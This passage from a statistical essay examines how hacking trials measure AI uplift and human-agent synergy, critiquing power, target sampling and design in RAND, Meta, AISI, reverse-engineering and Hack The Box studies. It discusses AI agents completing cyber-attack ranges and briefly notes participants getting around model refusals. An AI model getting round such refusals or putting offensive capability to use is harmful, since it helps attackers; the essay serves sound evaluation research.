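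Var(T − H − A) = 2σ²(operator)/p + [σ²(difficulty) + 3σ²(target by condition)]/q + 2σ²(residual)/(pq) + σ²(run)/(qR)

where σ²(run) is the variance between runs of the same agent on the same target. The table shows what remains with unlimited operators and runs.

| Targets | Smallest standard error, equal difficulty | Highest power for 10 points | Smallest standard error, difficulty variance 0.03 | Highest power for 10 points |
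|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1 | 11% | 17.3 | 9% |
| 10 | 7.7 | 25% | 9.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 5.5 | 45% | 6.7 | 32% |
| 48 | 3.5 | 81% | 4.3 | 64% |
| 71 | 2.9 | 93% | 3.6 | 80% |

These powers assume that researchers know the variances. In practice, they have to estimate the variation between targets from the targets in the trial. With three targets, an estimate must then be 4.3 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant, and the power in the first row drops from 11% to about 7%.

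Having few targets reduces power much less when the effect is large. With three targets, the smallest possible standard error of the uplift is 11.5 points, and the running example's uplift of 50 points is more than four times that. If the variances are known, enough operators can bring the power to detect this uplift to 99%, but the power to detect the 30-point gain over the agent can't exceed 74%. A trial with three targets can therefore be nearly useless for detecting the interaction even when it is adequate for detecting uplift.

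### These three targets or targets in general

The target term belongs in the standard error only if researchers want to draw conclusions about targets they didn't test. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) makes the general point with a sample from 100 clusters (groups of related observations). If those 100 are the only clusters in the population, the ordinary standard error is right, and one that allows for variation between clusters is too large. If the researchers drew them at random from a population of 1,000 clusters, the larger one is right for the same data, because the claim now covers clusters they didn't sample.

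When a claim is about three particular targets, their peculiarities are part of the effect being estimated. With the variances above and enough agent runs to make A practically exact, a trial with 115 operators per arm would have 80% power to detect a 10-point interaction on those three targets. The same trial would have at most 11% power to detect a 10-point interaction on targets in general. A claim about three targets is enough for a company that wants to know how a new agent would affect attacks on three systems it runs, but a government that wants to know whether the agent makes attackers more dangerous needs a claim about targets in general.

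Treating a result about the tested targets as a result about targets in general produces false positives. A common analysis averages each operator's results over all targets, then compares the two arms with a t-test. This accounts for operators and residuals but ignores the target term. With 20 operators per arm and three targets, the test uses a standard error of 8.6 points, while the real one for targets in general is 14.4. Even if the agent had no average effect across targets in general, the test would report a significant effect 24% of the time instead of 5%. Adding operators without adding targets makes this worse. With 200 operators per arm, the calculated standard error falls to 2.7 points while the real one stays near 12, and the false-positive rate reaches 65%.

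Choosing very similar targets reduces the target term but also narrows the claim. Judd and colleagues mention researchers who edit photographs of faces to remove beards and other oddities. This editing raises power, but the results then apply only to edited faces. Similarly, if every target in a trial were a small web application with the same kind of flaw, the results would apply only to applications like those.

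Repeating a trial with new operators but the same targets doesn't test whether the result holds for other targets, because a result caused by those particular targets will recur. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends a new but comparable set of stimuli (here, targets) for each replication, and often a larger one. New targets are expensive to build for cyber ranges, but if two trials use the same network, their agreement may reflect only that network.

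### Why a thousand agent runs are not a thousand observations

Researchers can run an agent against the same target hundreds of times, starting afresh each time, which they can't do with people because people remember the solution. Repeated runs let researchers separate the agent's luck from the target's difficulty, but don't show how the agent would do on other targets.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much precision repetition adds. They gave 16 language models 99 programming problems under two different prompts, with five runs for each combination, 15,840 runs in all. The variance of a model's average score over N problems with R runs each is

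[variance between problems + (average variance between runs of one problem)/R] / N

so more runs reduce only the second part. That part was small, because on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most.

Pooling all runs on all problems and calculating one interval as if the runs were independent can give an interval of the wrong width. For a typical model tested on 99 problems, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, because the calculation counted five runs of one problem as five problems. The same interval was about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only those 99 problems, because stable differences in difficulty were treated as random variation.

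A thousand runs on three targets is about 333 runs per target. The median correlation between runs of the same problem in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.744. At that value, the design effect is 1 + 332 × 0.744, or about 248, so the thousand runs provide about as much information about targets in general as four runs on four different targets. If A is 40%, its standard error is at most 1.5 points for these three targets and 24 points for targets in general.

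The correlation may well be lower for hacking agents. Zhou and colleagues studied models that wrote one answer, with settings that kept their output fairly predictable, and they don't extend their results to agents that use tools. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists further sources of variation between an agent's runs, including tool errors, ambiguous instructions and slow responses from the environment. But a lower correlation improves precision only to a limited extent. The variances assumed earlier give a correlation of about 0.2 for the agent, which makes the thousand runs equivalent to 15 independent ones. This equivalent number cannot exceed the number of targets divided by ρ, however many runs researchers add.

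Splitting a target into several flags doesn't create more independent targets, because the flags may all depend on the same initial break-in. Language-model tests have the same problem when several questions refer to one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample.

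### What ten runs on a cyber range can tell

When targets are cyber ranges, even the agent's success rate on a single target can be very uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives 2026 results for an early version of Anthropic's model, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

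The table also gives exact binomial intervals, which remain valid for small counts. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen equally rarely.

| Agent | Range | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
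| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The newer version completed The Last Ones twice as often as the early one, but a gap at least this large would appear in 37% of such comparisons even if the two were equally capable. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this better supports AISI's case that it is stronger.

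Suppose a trial on The Last Ones established that H is exactly 20% and T exactly 70%. If the agent alone succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the additive interaction could still lie anywhere between −15 and +43 points. Reducing the standard error of A to 3 points would take about 230 runs. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens (units of text a model reads and writes), so 230 runs could use up to 23 billion.

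The analysis so far covers one range. If researchers treated the two ranges as a random sample, the newer version's average would be 45%, with a standard error of 15 points. But with only two ranges, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval would extend 191 points in both directions and exclude no possible average. AISI has only two ranges, so it leaves them out of its estimates of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing.

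Having 32 steps in each run adds little precision. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats The Last Ones as one long task, whose steps form nine milestones on the way to a protected database. An agent that fails to steal a password early on may never reach the later machines, so ten runs don't provide 320 independent observations.

A standard error also doesn't measure how a range differs from the networks that attackers face. AISI says that its ranges have no active defenders and that the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. Sampling fifty undefended ranges would make the target term much smaller, but the ranges would still differ from those networks in the same ways.

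### Floors and ceilings

Some targets add almost nothing to a comparison, however many people attack them. In a **floor effect**, nobody succeeds in any condition, so H, A and T are all zero, as are the differences between them. Sperisen and colleagues report a near floor effect on RAND's harder challenges, where participants almost never succeeded even with AI. When there are no successes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies perfect precision. The exact interval for 0 successes in 20 attempts runs from 0% to 17%, so a substantial uplift could still exist.

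A **ceiling** is the opposite problem. If an agent always succeeds, as Claude Code now does on RAND's challenges, no team can beat it, so T − H − A cannot exceed −H. T would be the same whether the operator had excellent ideas or merely watched.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) shows a ceiling on one of two programming tasks. Every participant produced working code on the simpler task, with or without the coding assistant Copilot. On the harder task, 10 of 22 succeeded without Copilot and 20 of 22 with it. The uplift was zero on the first task and 45 points on the second, a much bigger gap than expected under the earlier assumption that uplift varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. Two tasks are too few to estimate that variation, but they illustrate how floors and ceilings create it, since an assistant can't help on a task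 that everyone already solves or that nobody can solve even with help.

The running example could come from three targets like these:

| Target | H | A | T | T − H − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 100% | 100% | −60 |
| Medium | 0% | 20% | 100% | +80 |
| Hard | 0% | 0% | 10% | +10 |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 70% | +10 |

Without the easy target, the average interaction would be +45 points, and without the medium one it would be −25. Even if researchers knew all nine rates exactly, the standard error of the average interaction across targets in general would be 40 points, nearly three times the limit of 14. The +10 average applies to these targets and is very weak evidence about human-agent teams elsewhere.

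A finer measure of success can recover some of the lost information. In the programming study, everyone finished the simpler task, but participants with Copilot took 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 without it. For targets that few attackers complete, researchers can count the steps each attacker finishes. No model before Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, so all earlier models would tie on completions. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, however, and the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. A gain in steps may not mean more completed attacks, because most attackers may fail at the last few steps.

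Researchers can also bring an agent's success rate below the ceiling by limiting its resources. AISI limits agents to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks because without the cap they succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can handle. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A similar cap in a trial would leave room for a human contribution, but A would then measure a weaker agent than the one attackers could run.

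## What published hacking trials could have detected

Published hacking trials have few operators and few targets, and most also lack a condition. Five studies show the range of designs. In RAND's trial, Aguirre and colleagues gave AI tools to half of 157 participants. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues had 62 Meta employees hack for an hour without a language model and then for an hour with one. In *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 48 people to figure out how two programs worked, with a model's help on one. Tang and colleagues ran autonomous agents on the challenges of a live competition. The largest study, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-assisted ones.

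None of the five trials measured H, A and T on the same targets with the same model, so none can estimate the additive interaction or the gain over the better of H and A at any sample size. Three of the trials can estimate a skill contrast.

| Study | Conditions | Who worked with AI | Interaction the data can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | H and T | a random half | skill contrast |
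| Wan and colleagues | H, then T, for everyone | everyone, always second | skill contrast, if practice helps novices and experts equally |
| Basque and colleagues | H and T for everyone | everyone, on one randomly chosen program | skill contrast |
| Tang and colleagues | A, plus human teams with mixed access to AI | anyone who joined the study | none |
| Hack The Box | H and T | teams that entered with an agent | none that supports a causal claim |

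### RAND's 13-point skill contrast

RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026, with challenges in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the upper skill tier consisted of "technical participants", only some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. A comparison between novices and experts could produce quite different results.

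The 13-point contrast comes from the easiest attack chain, where novices gained 18 points and technical participants 5. To estimate its precision, we can assume four equal groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), with about 30% of each group completing the chain. These numbers are not RAND's counts.

1. The variance of each group's success rate is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 39 = 0.0054.
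2. The contrast combines four such rates, so its variance is 0.0215 and its standard error is 14.7 points.
3. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 14.7, or about 41 points.
4. A true contrast of 13 points lies only 0.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a power of 14%.

The 95% confidence interval would run from −16 to +42 points, which is consistent with novices gaining far more than technical participants or gaining less. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

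| Assumption | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Power for 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 per group, 30% success | 14.7 | 41 | 14% |
| 39 per group, 10% success | 9.6 | 27 | 27% |
| Three-quarters of participants are novices, 30% success | 16.9 | 47 | 12% |
| Only a third of participants attempted this chain, 30% success | 25.4 | 71 | 8% |

Power stays below 30% in every row. Under the first set of assumptions, detecting a 13-point contrast with 80% power would take about 390 people in each group, or 1,560 in all, ten times RAND's sample.

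The trial was also too small to answer simpler questions reliably. Within one skill tier, the uplift has a standard error of about 10 points, so the trial could reliably detect an uplift among novices only if it was at least about 29 points. The novices' uplift of 18 points would fall short of significance, which fits Aguirre and colleagues' summary that their uplift estimates were generally insignificant. Pooling both tiers lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 20 points, but the average of the two tiers' uplifts, 18 and 5 points, is only 11.5. A trial of this size would usually produce results like these even if chatbots helped novices a good deal, so they don't show that 2025 chatbots were of little use to attackers.

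RAND also compared speeds among participants who completed a challenge. Novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. Including only people who finished can bias the comparison even when participants are randomised. If AI helps weaker novices to finish, the finishers with AI are a less able group than the finishers without it, and the speed ratio understates how much AI speeds up any given person.

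The largest uplift among novices came on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. More people reach the early questions, so a trial can measure a skill contrast there without the floor effect that made the two harder chains uninformative. However, the contrast would describe who gets started on an attack, which may differ from who finishes one.

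Model refusals also affected T. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer, and 40% of those people (roughly 16 of the 78 with AI) needed three or more follow-ups. If refusals hurt novices more, perhaps because they word their requests less carefully, the skill contrast partly measures how well people get around a safeguard, and it would be different for attackers whose model never refuses.

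### What the retest does to later trials on the same targets

In their June 2026 retest, Sperisen and colleagues had Claude Code solve all of RAND's challenges for under $20 in model fees, using plain prompts that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge. The human participants had been given eight hours.

One success per challenge doesn't establish a 100% success rate. If two models each solved three chains on a single run, six successes out of six would be consistent with a true rate as low as 54%. If the rate really is close to 100%, the additive interaction on these targets in a later trial with this agent would be −H, as with any target at the ceiling.

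The skill contrast also stops measuring teamwork, in a less obvious way. Write Hₙ and Hₛ for the success rates of novices and skilled operators without AI. If both groups reach 100% with the agent, the contrast is

(100 − Hₙ) − (100 − Hₛ) = Hₛ − Hₙ

If the agent brings both novices and skilled operators to the ceiling, the difference in their gains is just the skill gap between unaided people. If novices succeed 10% of the time unaided and skilled operators 30%, novices will gain 20 points more, even if nobody in either group did anything except start the agent. With enough operators, the result would probably be significant, since the two groups at the ceiling add almost no error. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence that agents work especially well with novices. RAND's trial avoided this problem because its chatbots were too weak to bring either group to the ceiling.

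In the retest, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system. Attempts in a trial are therefore not independent unless researchers restore the target to its original state after each one. Otherwise a later agent run starts with part of an earlier attacker's work already done, and A comes out too high.

### Meta's study and the order of conditions

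Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 405B in 2024. That model is far behind current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive. Half of the 62 volunteers were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs outside it. Each person first spent an hour on a challenge with only a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model as a chat assistant. The study measured how many phases each person completed, from mapping the network to gaining full control of a machine.

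Novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither change was significant. Each percentage is relative to that group's own baseline, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the difference between the two effects in phases.

Measuring each person twice removes stable differences in skill. A volunteer's change score is the number of phases completed with the model minus the number completed without it, and the skill contrast is the difference between the two groups' average change scores. With 31 people in each group, the standard error of this contrast is √(1/31 + 1/31), or 0.25, times the standard deviation of the change scores. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 0.71 standard deviations. If change scores had a standard deviation of one phase out of four, the smallest contrast the study could reliably detect would be about 0.7 phases.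 A novice who completed one phase without the model would have gained 0.22 phases from a 22% improvement. Wan and colleagues say that their study could detect only large effects.

The fixed order is a worse problem than the sample size. Everyone used the model second, after an hour of practice, so the measured change combines the effects of the model and of practice. Wan and colleagues name this confounder and two others: some second sessions ran into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers let the model finish long answers because observers were watching.

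Practice affects the uplift directly, but it affects the skill contrast only if novices and experts improve by different amounts, because equal improvements cancel when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. Novices probably learn more from an hour of hacking than professionals do. If practice helped novices complete an extra 0.3 phases and didn't help experts at all, the study would estimate a contrast of 0.3 phases even if the model were useless. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. Having a random half of each group use the model first would have removed it at no extra cost, apart from the effect of any habits that people carried over from the first hour.

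The study gives no usable value for A. Wan and colleagues tested Llama 3 models as autonomous agents in 85 runs against a Windows server that none of the volunteers attacked. Every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed, but failure on that one server can't establish that A was also zero on the volunteers' challenges.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Basque and colleagues randomised the order of sessions with and without a model, which Meta had fixed. Their 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts did reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the original source code. Each participant studied two programs in random order, and the researchers switched the model off for one of them, also chosen at random. Most participants therefore had the same two tasks in different combinations of order and model access,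 so practice could not systematically favour the sessions with a model.

Participants explained in writing how to obtain a secret from each program. They could not run the programs, so the study measured understanding rather than completed attacks. Two researchers scored every explanation out of 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points. The main outcome, the understanding rate, is the score divided by the minutes spent. Giving up early can produce a higher rate, since 2 points in 20 minutes (0.10 per minute) beats 6 points in 80 minutes (0.075).

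Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with the model and 0.04 without it, a nearly twofold improvement (p = 0.03). Experts improved slightly, but not significantly. The paper concludes that the model narrows the gap in expertise, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not test whether the model helped novices more than experts.

The published effect size for novices, 0.38, allows a rough estimate of what a test could have detected. It appears to be Cliff's delta, which compares every possible pair of one session with the model and one without. Delta is the share of pairs in which the session with the model scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower, so 0.38 corresponds to about 69% against 31%. With 24 sessions on each side, delta has a standard error of about 0.17 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.47. The difference between the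 novices' delta and the experts' has a standard error of about 0.24 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.67. If the model truly had no effect for experts and the novices' true delta were exactly 0.38, the power to detect that difference would be about 36%.

Comparing each participant's results with and without the model could have raised that figure. Each participant acted as their own control, according to a summary from EURECOM, one of the three institutions behind the study, but the paper's tests treat the two kinds of session as if they came from separate groups of people. If a person's two results had a correlation of 0.5, comparing them within each person would halve the variance and raise the power to roughly 60%. For the same reason, the novices' p-value of 0.03 is probably too high, if anything.

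The low precision also weakens the claim that novices with a model reach expert level. Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but with 24 people in each, they would often have missed a difference of 0.3 or 0.4 on the delta scale. Only an equivalence test could support the claim.

The published averages needed to calculate the contrast are inconsistent. In a check that the experts were better than the novices, the paper gives rates "without LLM assistance" of 0.08 for experts and 0.06 for novices, but elsewhere it gives the novices' rate without the model as 0.04. The check appears to have included sessions with the model, because the scores reported alongside those rates (4.79 and 3.12) match the averages over all sessions. The experts' 0.08 is therefore probably an average over both conditions too, which would leave no figure for the experts' uplift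 to subtract from the novices'.

The study also gives some evidence on whether a model can make people perform worse. Three participants reported a security flaw that did not exist after the model had suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. No such cases occurred without the model, but a three-to-none split would arise by chance in about a quarter of such studies. The paper also reports misunderstandings of any kind in 20 of the 96 explanations, 10 from sessions with the model and 10 from sessions without. The estimated effect on misunderstandings is therefore zero, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed an increase of 20 points. These counts don't support the claim in EURECOM's summary that participants followed false leads from the model in about 20% of sessions.

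These results apply only to the two programs tested. Participants scored about 1.2 points lower on one program than on the other, whatever their expertise. An analysis that ignored this difference would count it as random variation between a person's two sessions.

### Agents and humans on the same scoreboard

Unlike the other trials, the competition that Tang and colleagues studied had autonomous agents working on the same targets as people at the same time. Of its 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. All 41 had access to a chat assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers assigned nobody to work without it. The human scoreboard mixes these 41 with the 54 who competed outside the study, so its solve rates are neither H nor T.

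On average, human teams solved 25% of the challenges and the 12 agent configurations solved 33%. The gap varies from challenge to challenge, which gives the 8-point difference a standard error of about 4 points, even when generalising to similar challenges. The minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. A randomised trial with these 17 challenges would have been much more informative than one with three attack chains, and it would have needed no more people than the competition attracted.

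A is also hard to determine because it depends on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one agent solved 3 of the 17 challenges (18%) and another solved 12 (71%). The weaker agents had fixed sets of tools and custom commands, while the stronger ones could install whatever they needed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that more computation also helped, with performance improving by up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. An additive interaction of 10 points means little if different software around the same model can change A by 50 points.

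It is also unclear whether the humans in this competition would have added much to such an agent. Before the event, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they mostly pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, participants typically returned the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges thought some participants were simply acting as an interface between the AI and the computer. If so, T should be close to what the same assistant would achieve if it could run its own commands, but the study had no condition that tested this.

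Tang and colleagues also relate scores to expertise. Most participants with little hacking knowledge but much experience of using AI did reasonably well, whereas two of the three with good hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved at most one challenge. Two out of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Only 3 of the 41 participants counted as experts in hacking, so even random assignment would not have allowed a useful comparison between skill levels. Tang and colleagues do not claim statistical generality, and their study is valuable mainly for its detailed record of how people worked with the assistant.

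### Why a thousand teams don't settle the question

NeuroGrid, the competition that Hack The Box analysed, ran for 72 hours in November 2025 with 36 challenges in nine fields. The AI teams connected an agent to the competition platform and kept a human in the loop. Of the 120 AI teams that attempted a challenge, 87 solved at least one (72.5%, though the report gives 73.3%), compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams (46%). The difference is 26.5 points, with a standard error of only 4.4. Most of that error comes from the small number of AI teams. A balanced trial with the same precision would have needed about 233 teams on each side, far more than any of the randomised trials had.

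The report describes no random assignment, although it calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind. Teams entered as either human-only or AI teams. People who connect an agent to a hacking platform and enter it in a competition probably differ from the other entrants in skill, motivation and spare time. A standard error of 4.4 points reflects sampling variation but not any such differences, which would remain however many teams took part.

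Another problem with the skill pattern is that Hack The Box groups teams by final ranking, which depends on how many challenges they solved. The groups are therefore defined by the outcome itself, measured after the agents had done their work. Hack The Box reports that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate among all teams, 2.84 times among the top 25%, 2.3 times among the top 10% and 1.69 times among the top 5%. It applies these figures to early-career, mid-career and elite staff, and Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* also describes the advantage as narrowing with skill. But the "early-career" figure covers every team, including the elite ones.

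Sorting teams by the outcome can produce this pattern even when skill plays no part. Suppose every human-only team has a 15% chance of solving each of the 36 challenges and every AI team has a 30% chance, so that scores among teams of the same kind differ only by luck.

| | Human-only teams | AI teams | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average solved, all teams | 5.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
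| Average solved, top 5% of each kind | 10.1 | 16.7 | 1.65 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.65 even though everyone is equally skilled. In the same data, the difference in challenges solved grows, so on that scale agents would appear to help the best teams most.

Real differences in skill would also make the ratio fall without any skill contrast. If an agent adds 20 percentage points to every team's success rate, a weak team goes from 10% to 30%, a ratio of 3, while a strong team goes from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.4. As teams approach the maximum of 36 challenges, the ratio must approach 1 whatever the agent contributes.

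The headline ratio of 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box averaged. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams had a solve rate of 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. The rest of the gap probably arises because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. A challenge that 6% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve contributes a ratio of 6, and it counts as much as one that half of all teams solve.

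The report emphasizes that the best human team had a perfect score of 36, compared with 32 for the best AI team, but this is weak evidence that elite humans outperform AI teams. There were 958 human teams and 120 AI teams, and the best of 958 will usually beat the best of 120 drawn from the same distribution.

The skill pattern may still be real. RAND's estimates and the reverse-engineering study point in the same direction, and both used random assignment. But NeuroGrid adds little evidence for it, because the pattern would probably have appeared whether or not novices gain more. To test it, the organisers could have measured skill before the competition, for example from earlier results on the same platform, and randomly assigned access to the agent.

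### Why skilled operators and ranges are scarce

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is an extreme case. It gave one newcomer an agentic framework and compared their results on five challenges with those of 29 people who had entered a competition the year before. With one person in the AI group, researchers cannot estimate how much AI users differ, but they can rank the newcomer among the 30. If AI made no difference and every rank were equally likely, the newcomer would come first or last 2 times in 30 (6.7%), so no rank could be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. The study's strength is its detailed record of how one person learned, which would be hard to collect in a larger trial.

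Trials stay small largely because participants are hard to recruit. Basque and colleagues say that expert reverse engineers are hard to find and schedule, and they built a browser-based platform so that people could take part whenever they had time. They recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts, at eight universities and six security companies. Of the 153 practitioners who answered their initial survey, 51 took part in the experiment, and 48 produced usable data. Another 13 experts helped design and test the two programs, which disqualified them as participants.

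Participants in that study spent an average of 2.3 hours and received a $50 gift card, or about $22 an hour. That is enough for people who are curious or who know the researchers, but the going rate for recognised experts seems to be much higher. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment page from a Stanford project, offers a flat $2,000 for about ten hours. Detecting the 13-point contrast in RAND's trial with 80% power would take about 780 skilled operators, half with AI and half without. At Trinity's rate, they would cost about $1.6 million, excluding novices' pay and the cost of building targets.

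Meta avoided this cost by asking its own staff to volunteer, and found 31 experts in offensive security. Few organisations employ that many, and experts from one company may share training and habits that other attackers lack.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. RAND took about five months to run 157 people through its trial, none of whom had to be an expert. At that pace, 1,560 participants would take more than four years. Agents overtook the chatbots RAND tested within a few months of the trial's end, so a four-year trial would either average over several generations of AI or keep testing an obsolete model. Running sessions in parallel would shorten the trial, but only if enough participants were available at once.

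Small challenges are easier to obtain than full networks. The organisers of the university competition had 17 new challenges written with support from a security firm, and Hack The Box used 36. AISI compared seven models released over eighteen months, but on only two networks. It could add models easily because each new one ran on the same networks. Adding a third network would have meant designing another chain of weaknesses that fit together and checking that an attacker could complete it.

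Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include live defenders, but this would worsen the shortage of people because a trial would need skilled people on both sides. Defenders would also add variation to the results, as operators do, and a trial with one defending team could not separate the difficulty of the network from the defenders' skill.

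## How small trials exaggerate synergy or reverse its sign

When a small trial finds a significant interaction, its estimate is usually far too large and occasionally has the wrong sign. This happens because, with few operators, an estimate can reach significance only if chance pushes it far from the true value. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe the distortion with two numbers. The **exaggeration ratio**, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The **sign error rate**, or Type S error, is the share of significant estimates whose sign is wrong. Both are defined over many hypothetical repetitions of the same trial.

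### From a normal estimate to the two errors

The true additive interaction in the running example (H = 20%, A = 40%, T = 70%) is 10 points. With 15 operators per arm, independent attempts and enough agent runs to measure A almost exactly, estimates of the interaction roughly follow a normal distribution around that value.

1. The variance of T − H is (0.16 + 0.21)/15 = 0.0247, so the standard error is 15.7 points.
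2. An estimate is significant only if it lies more than 1.96 × 15.7, or about 31 points, from zero.
3. The true interaction is 10/15.7 = 0.64 standard errors above zero. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The probability of an estimate above +31 points is 1 − Φ(1.96 − 0.64) = 9.3%, and the probability of one below −31 points is Φ(−1.96 − 0.64) = 0.5%.
4. The power is the sum of the two, about 10%. The sign error rate is the second probability divided by the sum, about 5%.
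5. The significant estimates average 38 points in size, so the exaggeration ratio is 3.8.

Gelman and Carlin calculate the exaggeration ratio by simulation, but for a normal estimate there is also a formula. If x is the true effect in standard errors, P₊ and P₋ are the two probabilities from step 3, and φ is the height of the normal curve, then

exaggeration ratio = [x(P₊ − P₋) + φ(1.96 − x) + φ(1.96 + x)] / [x(P₊ + P₋)]

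Out of 1,000 such trials, about 93 would report a significant positive interaction, 5 a significant negative one and 902 nothing significant. The smallest significant estimate is three times the true interaction. A significant positive result requires at least 11 more successes in the team arm than in the human-alone arm, for example 13 of 15 operators against 2 of 15. The true rates give 10.5 and 3 successes on average, a difference of 7.5. A significant negative result requires the team arm to do hardly better than the human-alone arm, for example 7 successes against 6.

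If researchers keep all 1,000 estimates, the average is 10 points, which matches the true effect. But about 26% of the estimates are negative and so have the wrong sign. The average size, ignoring the sign, is 15 points. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) shows that any unbiased estimate exaggerates the size of the effect on average, because a large error in the wrong direction also counts as a large effect.

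The significance filter also makes confidence intervals less reliable in low-powered trials. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that when power is below 50%, the usual interval around a significant estimate contains the true value less often than its confidence level implies. In the example, only about 70% of the 95% intervals from significant trials contain the true 10 points.

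### How the errors shrink as power grows

Both errors depend only on how many standard errors separate the true effect from zero. The second column gives the number of operators per arm that produces each distance in the running example. The normal approximation is very rough with only five per arm.

| True effect, in standard errors | Operators per arm | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Sign error | Negative estimates, no filter |
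|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5 | 6% | 6.8 | 16% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 18 | 11% | 3.5 | 4% | 24% |
| 1.4 | 73 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 2.8 | 291 | 80% | 1.1 | about 1 in a million | 0.3% |

The second row also describes a balanced trial that has 80% power to detect its main effect and whose interaction is half as large as that effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* simulates this case and finds that the significant positive estimates of the interaction average 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true interaction.

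Sign errors disappear much faster than exaggeration as trials grow. According to Gelman and Carlin, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors become a problem when it is below 10%. A small hacking trial is therefore more likely to exaggerate an interaction than to reverse its sign, unless the interaction is tiny. With 15 operators per arm, the sign error rate is 5% for a true interaction of 10 points, 18% for 5 points and 36% for 2 points.

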